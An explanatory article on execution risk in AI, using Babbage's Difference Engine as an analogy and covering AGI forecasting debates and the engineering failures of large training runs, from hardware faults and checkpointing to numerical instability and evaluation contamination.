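# Execution risk in AI: from a sound design to a working system, and what it means for predicting AGI

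## What is a sound AI design, and what remains to be done once there is one?

Execution risk in artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that a design that is right in principle fails, or arrives late, because of how people build, combine, fund or run it. It matters most for predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some leading researchers think the design for such a system already exists in outline. If they are right, the arrival of AGI depends on whether the remaining work succeeds and how long it takes. In one well-documented case from computing, a machine with a good design went unbuilt for more than a century.

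Between 1847 and 1849 the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a hand-cranked machine that would calculate mathematical tables and print them. It reduced every calculation to addition. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37. Those differences differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6, and this last difference is the same for any consecutive cubes. A machine that can only add can therefore find the next cube by adding 6 to 18 to get 24, 24 to 37 to get 61, and 61 to 64 to get 125. Babbage offered the plans to the British government in 1852, got no encouragement, and never built the machine. The Science Museum in London later built it, and the machine completed its first full calculation on 29 November 1991.

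*Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (Doron Swade, 1993) attributes Babbage's failure to a loss of money and goodwill rather than to Victorian metalwork, which histories of computing had usually blamed. Swade led the museum's project, and colleagues who measured surviving parts of Babbage's earlier engine found them accurate to about two thousandths of an inch, which was good enough. The earlier engine had cost the government £17,470, at a time when a steam locomotive cost £784, and work on it stopped in 1833 after a quarrel over payment with the chief engineer.

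The drawings gave no tolerances, materials or methods of manufacture. Babbage had included no way to lock the number wheels once an operator had set them, and the mechanism for carrying tens could not work as drawn because the wheels turned the wrong way. None of these faults was in the machine's logic, and the museum's team found a fix for each. But the contractor went bankrupt in June 1990, just before signing, and the museum had to hire the contractor's two engineers within a day. Supposedly identical parts from computer-controlled tools were not interchangeable and had to be fitted by hand. The museum's catalogue entry, *Babbage's Difference Engine No 2*, dates the main part to June 1991, but the machine kept jamming until late November. The printer took until 2002. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that the original failure had as much to do with politics, economics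 and personalities as with technology.

### What the builders of an AI system build

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its architecture is the plan for how those values combine to turn an input into an output. Most leading language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. An architecture can do nothing useful until the model is trained. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict a large body of data, much of it text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and carry out long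 tasks.

All this happens on a GPU cluster, which is thousands of processors, of a type first made for graphics, wired together to work on one job. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025) that a pretraining run occupies an entire data center for months, and that a substantially bigger run has to wait for a new data center, which takes years.

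An AI design includes the training methods, the data and the scale as well as the architecture. It is sound if there is good reason to think that a correct, large enough implementation would have the intended ability. A demonstrated capability is an ability that a built system has shown in a test others can check, whatever the system costs and whether or not anyone buys it. For AGI, the test depends on the definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is much harder.

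### Four grounds for calling a design sound

"Good reason to think" can mean very different things. At its most rigorous it means a theorem, and general intelligence has one. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical description of an agent that acts in an unknown world and collects rewards. It treats every world that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gets a weight $w_\nu$, which falls off exponentially with the length of the shortest program that produces it, so that simple worlds count for more. The agent's forecast is the weighted mixture

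$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$$

After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then looks ahead through the possible sequences of actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under $\xi$. No other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable worlds with those weights. This result holds only on average, so a large transformer may do better on a particular set of tests, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

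No computer can run AIXI, however. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far from computable it is, starting from a lenient standard called limit computability. A program meets this standard if its answers eventually converge on the right one, even if there is no limit on how long that takes and no way to tell how close they are. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal that fails even this standard would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI fails it for two reasons. First, when two actions are equally good, either will do, but establishing that they are exactly equal may take forever. Second, the original formula for long-run value assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter fix the first problem by accepting an agent that comes within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining value step by step. The resulting agent is limit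 computable but still far from practical.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports impressive performance from a computable approximation. Fourteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still describe practical, scalable algorithms as elusive. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to show how to build a combustion engine. The original AIXI is hardly a sound design by the definition above, since no implementation could be large enough. The theorem supplies a target and some reason to think that pretraining leads towards it, because pretraining also amounts to learning to predict and compress a very wide range of data. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

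The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, uses this argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He reasons that because people learn quickly and reliably from little data, there must be a way to do it. He adds that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which could make the feat harder to copy. The brain is evidence that a sound design exists, but it comes without a blueprint and does not show that any current design is the right one. Still, knowing that something is possible has practical value. Sutskever expects that if one company builds a human-like learner, its rivals will not see how it was done but will know to look for a way.

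Researchers trust most machine-learning designs because they work at small scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. Sutskever says no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he equates to roughly two of today's. He also says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were so limited that their demonstrations convinced nobody. Even a convincing small demonstration doesn't show that an idea will work at large scale. Patel objected that the transformer became established because researchers kept confirming it with more and more computing power, and asked how a company with fifty promising ideas could tell the next transformer from the brittle ones. Sutskever answered that showing a new approach works does not require the largest possible computer. That seems right for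 showing that an idea has merit, but a smaller test may not reveal every fault in the full system. Before building the Difference Engine, the museum made a small trial piece that added two-digit numbers and carried correctly, but the full three-ton machine still jammed for months.

The remaining ground is a trend. McGrew says that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, so each equal gain requires multiplying that power again. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which combines improvements in hardware, spending and algorithms. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. If the trend held to the end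 of the decade, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold.

This kind of extrapolation has a better record than most AI forecasting, at least over short ranges. But the past gains already depended heavily on execution, since the gains in algorithms came largely from many small, cumulative improvements, and somebody had to get each of them working. Extending the curve assumes that engineers will keep succeeding at the same rate. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power, also does not directly predict what people want to know, such as whether the model can run a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or only with its logarithm, and that difference accounts for most of the disagreement about the next ten years.

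### Research, execution and deployment

Research risk is the risk that a project fails because its idea is wrong, which was not Babbage's problem. Execution risk is the risk that the idea is right but nobody turns it into a working system in time. Deployment comes later, when a system works but people have yet to adopt it. Difference Engine No. 2 was never usefully deployed, because by 1991 nobody needed a mechanical calculator to print tables. Discussions of AGI often confuse deployment with research and execution. TIME reported in January 2025 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A system could have every ability in OpenAI's public definition and still miss that mark because price competition kept its profits down.

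The line between research and execution is less clear. The faulty carry mechanism could count as an error in the design or as a problem of building. Swade's team treated it as a drafting error, because the principle was sound and mirror-reversing the parts fixed it. But if "the design" means the drawings themselves, it was unsound. The less detailed the description of a design, the easier it is to call the design sound, and the more work is left to execution. The same applies to claims that we already have the design for AGI.

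Engineers use a finer scale for the stages in between. NASA began developing its technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the current version has nine:

| Level | What people have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Observed a basic principle, then worked out an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
| 4–5 | Made components work together, in a laboratory and then in realistic conditions |
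| 6–7 | Demonstrated a prototype, in realistic conditions and then in the real setting |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and passed its qualifying tests |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in service |

Babbage's plans of 1849 would be at about level 2. The trial piece of 1989 reached level 3 or 4, and the calculation of November 1991 about level 8. AI is harder to place on the scale. A language model can be at level 9 as a writing assistant and at level 3 or 4 as a component of AGI. It is also not obvious how to tell which level a would-be AGI has reached. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed the field's tests and concluded that success at human level may be relatively easy to recognise, but that measures of partial progress remain controversial.

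For forecasting, the coarse split does more work than the nine levels. Write $D$ for the event that a sound design is available in time, and $W$ for the event that people make it work by the date in question. Then

$$P(\text{AGI by the date}) = P(D) \times P(W \mid D)$$

where the second factor is the chance of success given that the design is there. Suppose one forecaster puts $P(D)$ at 80% and $P(W \mid D)$ at 50%, and another puts them at 45% and 90%. Both arrive at about 40%. Now a new learning method appears and raises $P(D)$ to 95% for both of them. The first forecaster moves to 48% and the second to 86%. (The numbers are invented.) So a single headline probability says little about how its owner ought to respond to news. The factors also interact through time, because a design that turns up a year before the date leaves only a year to build it.

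### Is the design for AGI already in hand?

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Rumours then spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, and by 20 January, according to Fortune (2025), Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations. The two statements are consistent if the first is about $D$ and the second about $W$. Others doubted the first statement. TIME quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who thought there was too much uncertainty for categorical declarations and pointed to robotics. It also reported that the AI commentator Gary Marcus rejected the idea that AGI was basically solved.

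McGrew expects that people looking back from 2035 will find that only three fundamental concepts mattered: language models built on transformers, the scaling up of their pretraining, and reasoning. McGrew bases this on what happened inside OpenAI. In 2020, with GPT-3 just trained, the staff already foresaw the next steps, including bigger pretraining runs, models that handle images as well as text, and eventually a model that operates a computer. Most of the work in the following years went into things they had foreseen. Even an obvious improvement, letting a reasoning model use tools while it thinks, took six months to build and release. McGrew calls the refinement still to come "extremely hard".

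That puts nearly all the remaining risk in execution, but it is a weaker claim than the podcast's title. McGrew was talking about the concepts behind "more and more intelligence", and said the result might be AGI or something different. The 2020 roadmap is good evidence that insiders can see several years ahead, but it cannot show that this work will lead to AGI.

Sutskever, who McGrew says was in the same room in 2020, reads the situation differently. In Patel's November 2025 interview, Sutskever describes an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now a return to research "with big computers". He says current methods will go some distance and then "peter out", which he attributes to poor generalization. Models learn far less from each example than people do, and what they learn transfers less reliably. He compares them to a student who practises competitive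 programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to the better career.

One explanation is that evolution gave us the equivalent of the other 9,900 hours, and Sutskever partly accepts this for vision and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, an example he credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but they start with eyesight that evolved over a very long time. People also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, which suggests to Sutskever that humans have a better learning algorithm. He estimated that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. LeCun also thinks the present approach is missing something basic, and has proposed an architecture built around a learned model of the world.

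One early argument that AI did not yet have a finished design now looks weak. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models cannot reason, citing their failures at long multiplication and abstract puzzles. Genewein and colleagues list things AI systems had done by 2026, including constructing a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These results make it hard to maintain that models only match patterns, at least in any sense that would limit what they can do.

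These results are weaker evidence against Sutskever's position than they might seem. The student with 10,000 hours of practice would also produce remarkable proofs. Sutskever said the missing capacity was learning new work from little experience, and the same DeepMind report still lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the practical limitations of current models. It describes the architecture of a future AGI as "more concrete than ever (but not certain)", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The results do weaken any confidence that current methods were about to stop producing progress in 2025.

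In 2026 the two sides have shown their positions mostly through their actions. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September Altman publicly emphasized that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Sutskever's company now seems to have something to build. It gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by late August the company had raised $7 billion and might soon show a first product. A Hebrew article in the same newspaper, Asaf Gilad's *Investment from Nvidia and a Launch Date* (2026), described the aim as overcoming the memory limits of existing models so that they adapt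 to each user in real time. If that works, it would supply part of what Sutskever said was missing.

The missing ideas may also come from AI systems themselves. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differ mainly over the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and, before 2029, produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20% and thinks full automation of work will most likely arrive around 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, it does not matter much whether people already have the complete design, because machines would soon do both the research and the building.

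## What has to go right in a large training run?

Whether people or machines do the building, most of the execution risk in AI lies in the large training run, in which thousands of processors have to work as one computer for weeks or months. Some failures are obvious, such as when a processor fails and the job stops. These mostly cause delays, which engineers can estimate in advance. Other failures are silent, meaning that the job keeps running but gives wrong results with no error message. Silent failures can lower the quality of the finished model, and nobody can count the ones that go undetected.

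| Stage | Condition | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The model sees the intended text in the intended mix | Files will not load | Files are outdated or badly mixed |
| Chips and power | Enough working chips are free for months | A chip dies | A chip miscalculates |
| Network | Every chip gets its data on time | A link breaks | A link slows down |
| Parallel software | The pieces of the model act as one | The job crashes | Pieces start with the wrong values |
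| Numerical precision | Rounding does no harm | A number overflows | Small errors build up |
| Optimisation | The model's error keeps falling | Training diverges | The model learns less than it should |
| Recovery | A recent, complete copy of the run exists | The restart fails | The run resumes from a damaged copy |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward favours the intended behaviour | Scores collapse | The model learns something else |
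| Evaluation | The tests are new to the model | A test will not run | The model has already seen the answers |

### Data, chips, power and network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a run, engineers convert the training text to tokens, mix the sources in fixed proportions and freeze the result, so that a restarted run gets the same data in the same order. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, calls this step "the first wall". The talk describes training runs with more than two trillion tokens on Aurora, the supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

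Most mistakes at this stage produce no error message. If somebody changes the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, every file made with the old one is out of date. If engineers join the data sources end to end instead of mixing them, the model forgets the earlier ones. Software updates can also disturb the random numbers a run depends on. The Argonne team incorporated 46 updates to its training software in seven weeks. After each one, it ran 50 training steps under fixed conditions and checked that the results matched the old ones bit for bit.

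In 2025 the size of a run depended heavily on how many chips a company could spare. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Each full GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the computing power of the one before. The same increase for GPT-5 would have taken about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations and occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

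Electricity can be as scarce as chips. *TPUv7* (Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, named power as Google's main bottleneck. Google also often took up to three years to sign an agreement with a new data-center supplier.

New chips are less reliable than established ones. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on recently introduced processors, reports thousands of wasted processor-hours a week. OpenAI seems to have had some of this trouble too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that a difficult start with Nvidia's hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time, and Brockman agreed.

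The chips also have to exchange results at every step, so the slowest connection can hold up all the others. *MCCL* (2026) describes network failures as a near certainty in clusters of more than 10,000 chips. A dead link is fairly easy to find, but one that has only slowed down is harder. Slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average.

### Splitting one model across many chips

The simplest way to use many chips is to give each group a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each copy computes a gradient, the set of small parameter changes that would reduce its error, and the copies average their gradients before updating their parameters. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also split layers across chips or give different layers to different chips. These divisions must leave the mathematics unchanged, but a mistake in one can change it without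 crashing the run.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, made such a mistake with SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. Its *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains that after about a trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was scoring worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point, even though its loss (the measured error on its training data) had looked normal. The team eventually found that chips sharing a layer had all started from the same random seed, which correlated parameters that should have been independent. It fixed the bug and restarted training from the beginning. The model had been learning, but less well than it should have, and the team might have finished the run if it had not had a predecessor to compare it with.

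A job can also stop making progress without crashing. On 23 May 2026, an Argonne run logged its 37th step and then stopped logging. No process had died, so a check for live processes would have passed. After 30 minutes without a new log entry, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced one machine on a guess and relaunched. The new attempt reached step 296 before its allotted time ran out. Foreman notes that this happened on a Friday night with nobody attending.

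### Rounding and loss spikes

To save memory and time, chips store most of a model's numbers in 16 bits or fewer. One common format, bf16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. It cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258, so the order of the additions changes the answer. A training run performs so many additions that engineers have to make sure these errors stay harmless.

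Foreman's team reached the limits of the bf16 number format with a model of 80 billion parameters. The team tried three optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into parameter changes. The runs failed at steps 5, 9 and 14, when the gradients grew to infinity and the loss became "not a number", a value that invalidates any calculation that uses it. One attempt used about 6,100 node-hours, where a node is one machine in the cluster. The loss was still flat one step before the end, so it gave no warning of the failure. Because three different optimisers had failed in the same way, Foreman attributed the problem to using bf16 at that model size rather than to the tuning. The remedy was to keep the parameter changes small for longer at the start of training and to cap the size of the gradients. By then, the team had finished two runs of a model with two billion parameters.

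Even when the numbers hold, the steps can be too large. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is a valley with curvature $\lambda$, and $w$ is the distance from the bottom. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each step, one step of training gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $\lambda$ is below 2, each step brings the parameters closer to the bottom of the valley in the loss. If it is 2.5, each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, 1.5 times as far from the bottom, and the loss shoots up. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) works through an example with just two parameters. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, which moves the parameters to a flatter part of the valley, where the same learning rate is safe. So a sudden jump in the loss, called a loss spike, can resolve on its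 own. Whether this happens in large runs is still an open question.

Loss spikes are common in large runs, but some teams have had more trouble with them than others. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes. The team credited a method that scales down certain parameters whenever the values they produce grow too large.

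DeepSeek's V3 had trained smoothly, but its next major model was larger and harder to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rolling back helped only for a while before the loss spikes returned. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Training was more stable when the router and the rest of the model updated out of step, and an automatic detector switched this mode on only after a spike. The team also limited some of the model's internal values to between −10 and 10.

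Removing the data that seems to cause a loss spike can harm the model. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found in small models that skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens eliminated the major spikes but consistently made the model learn less well. The tokens linked to spikes also followed no pattern that a team could use in a real run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a group of models of up to 375 billion parameters, flagged a spike whenever the loss was far outside its recent range, and found that spikes persisted late into training.

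### How often a run breaks, and what checkpoints save

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model is still the usual reference for hardware failures. Meta trained the model on 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78% of them, but that automatic recovery kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

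These figures give a failure rate per chip. The run used 16,384 × 54 × 24, or about 21.2 million, GPU-hours. Dividing by 419 gives one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, so a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions. If failures are independent and any one of them stops the whole job, the expected time between them for $N$ chips is

$$M = \frac{50{,}700}{N}\ \text{hours}$$

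That is about 5 hours for 10,000 chips and 30 minutes for 100,000.

Without saving its progress, a large run would almost certainly never finish. If failures occur at random times, with a mean time $M$ between them, the chance of getting through a period $t$ without one is $e^{-t/M}$. For 10,000 chips, the chance of a single uninterrupted day is less than 1%, and for 54 days it is about one in $10^{111}$. Engineers therefore save checkpoints. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the complete state of training, including the parameters, the optimiser state and the random seeds. After a crash, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since then.

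Saving too often wastes time as well. If each save stops training for $\delta$ seconds and the team saves every $\tau$ seconds, then saving takes up a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of the run. A crash loses half an interval on average, which costs a further $\tau/2M$. The total is smallest when

$$\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Foreman measured about 24 seconds to save a checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a cluster of 10,000 chips should save every 16 minutes and would lose about 5% of its time, while a cluster of 100,000 should save every 5 minutes and would lose about 16%. Copying the state to ordinary memory first and writing it to disk in the background cut the pause to 5.4 seconds, which would halve the 16% loss. But Argonne's first version of this let too many machines write at once, which clogged the network that the training was using and crashed the job. The team now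 limits how many machines write at a time. It also writes a completion marker last so that nobody mistakes a partial checkpoint for a complete one.

Restarting after a failure also takes time away from training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring job at Meta spent 95–97% of its time on useful training when it ran on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3 had used. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's data pointed to a failure every 18 minutes, and each restart took up to 10 minutes. That left 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Re-establishing the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

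Eighteen minutes is also shorter than the Llama 3 rate implies, and much shorter than the 32,000-GPU job implies. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one interruption every 50 minutes at that rate. Either failures increase faster than the number of chips, or the two figures measure different things.

Meta changed its system so that a failed chip no longer restarts the whole run. The cluster holds several copies of the model, and only the copy using the failed chip drops out while the others continue. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%. Meta measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs, but it tested the effect on the model's accuracy on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

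Restarting fixes many failures without any repairs. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Newer hardware is not always more reliable. One production study found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

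Based on these numbers, crashes seem to be an expensive but manageable part of execution risk. A company that loses half its computing time to crashes needs about twice as long or twice as many chips, and it can know this before it starts.

### Chips that give wrong answers

A faulty chip may also return a wrong number and keep running, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Both figures include only the cases that somebody noticed.

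On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults of this sort caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta looks for such machines by running identical training on many machines, with all randomness switched off, and checking whether any produce a different result.

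ByteDance's figures also support this. Over three months, its monitoring system detected 38,236 failures that gave a clear error signal and 5,948 that did not, or about one in seven of the total.

### The training of GPT-4.5

The best public account of what this is like for a frontier team is a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025. In it, Sam Altman talks with three of the people who built GPT-4.5, which the company had released that February. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* gives notes and quotations from the conversation.

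The project began about two years before the release, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was coming. OpenAI aimed to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Planning started a year before the training run. The team did several smaller training runs, called de-risking runs, to find problems before the full one. It added new features in a careful order to check that each gain persisted with scale. The model designers and computer systems designers worked together on the model's architecture for six to nine months before launch. The work took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

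OpenAI's team launched the run with problems still unsolved, as they said they almost always do, because waiting for every fix would have delayed it unreasonably. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the run had to span several, and the software used to train GPT-4 could not support that. Failures were frequent early on because the hardware was new and the team had not seen some of the failure types before. According to a summary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that at its scale OpenAI sees kinds of failure that the hardware's vendors have never seen. Progress was at first so slow that the projected finish was something like two years away. As engineers repaired the system during the run, failure rates fell and the projected finish moved much closer.

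The strangest fault was in `torch.sum`, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. OpenAI had written its own code for most of the heavy calculation and used PyTorch for minor operations. With certain data, `torch.sum` ran code that few other users ever reached and accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory. This caused several bugs that had different symptoms and seemed unrelated. When the team voted on the most likely cause, `torch.sum` got the fewest votes. Once an engineer found and fixed the faulty line, all of these bugs disappeared.

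Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the problem as "silent correctness failures". That is only partly right, because OpenAI staff also described infrequent crashes, one in every hundred or thousand steps. Restarting would have dealt with each crash, and a less persistent team could have blamed them all on bad hardware. The staff said that about half of the worrying trends they saw in a run turned out not to be real problems, so it is not obvious when persistence is worth the effort.

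OpenAI overcame the execution risk in training GPT-4.5, but doing so took a lot of time and many people. The case also suggests that repeating a success takes much less of both. By the time of the conversation, OpenAI thought it could retrain a model like GPT-4 with a far smaller team.

### Did OpenAI's pretraining stall?

SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2025 that GPT-4o, from May 2024, was the last new frontier model that OpenAI had both pretrained successfully at full scale and "broadly deployed". Many readers took this as evidence of a deep technical problem, but the words "broadly deployed" matter, because OpenAI had clearly completed a larger run. OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet, as a "research preview". The run had worked, but the model was not worth the cost for most uses. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that it was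 so expensive to operate that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute helped most. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training (everything done to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning). New methods for teaching models to reason then let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could match a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for $22 million in all.

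OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the necessary experiments, and faced competitive pressure to release something. This is an outsider's inference, and the dollar figures are rough. If it is right, OpenAI held back because the new methods were not ready for a model of that size. That is also an execution problem, but a more temporary one than a failure of pretraining.

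Events since then fit Epoch AI's account better than the gloomier one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* described it as the first base model the company had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5, and reported that it went to all paying ChatGPT users. That release ended the gap SemiAnalysis had described, which had lasted almost two years. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Brockman would not tell Stratechery whether Astra involved a new pretraining run, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*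 has since announced an update to the model.

### When training and inference software disagree

Reinforcement learning brought its own silent fault, which destabilised many runs in 2025. In this training, one copy of the model attempts the tasks and another learns from the scored attempts. The first copy runs on inference software, which is built to generate text quickly, and the second runs on training software. Both copies have the same parameters and should give every token the same probability. But the two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the probabilities differ slightly.

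Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the training software gives to an answer $y$, $\mu(y)$ for the probability under the inference software, and $R(y)$ for the reward. A basic update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

which is an average over answers drawn from $\pi$. The actual answers come from $\mu$, so the average is slightly wrong. The error can compound over a long answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the two programs differed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, then over 10,000 tokens their probabilities for the whole answer would differ by a factor of about 22,000. Real differences partly cancel out. Even so, some runs improved for a while and then collapsed, with nothing in the logs to explain it.

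One fix is to multiply each term in the average by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. This would make the average exact, but a few answers with huge ratios could then dominate the update. Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, proposed capping the ratio, which introduces a little error but makes the update more stable.

Other fixes reduce the disagreement itself. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched from bf16 to fp16, an older 16-bit format that keeps eleven significant binary digits instead of eight. Its rounding is eight times finer, but it covers a much smaller range of values, which makes overflow more likely. In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so some teams record the router's choices during generation and reuse them in training.

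Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, went furthest. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending a model the same request 1,000 times, on settings that should always give the same answer, and getting 80 different answers. They differed because the software added numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it was handling. The company rewrote the key operations to use a fixed order. In a reinforcement-learning test, the copy of the model generating text and the copy being trained then agreed exactly, and training stayed stable, though generating text took longer.

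### Tests that no longer measure anything

Many faults leave no error message, so teams often depend on evaluation to find them. Hugging Face found its parallelism bug this way, and Meta found some of its corrupted parameters. Evaluation can also fail silently. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes many public tests, or close variants of them, so a change that only helps the model memorise will look like a gain in intelligence. To avoid this with GPT-4.5, OpenAI measured how well the model predicted internal company code that OpenAI knew had never been online.

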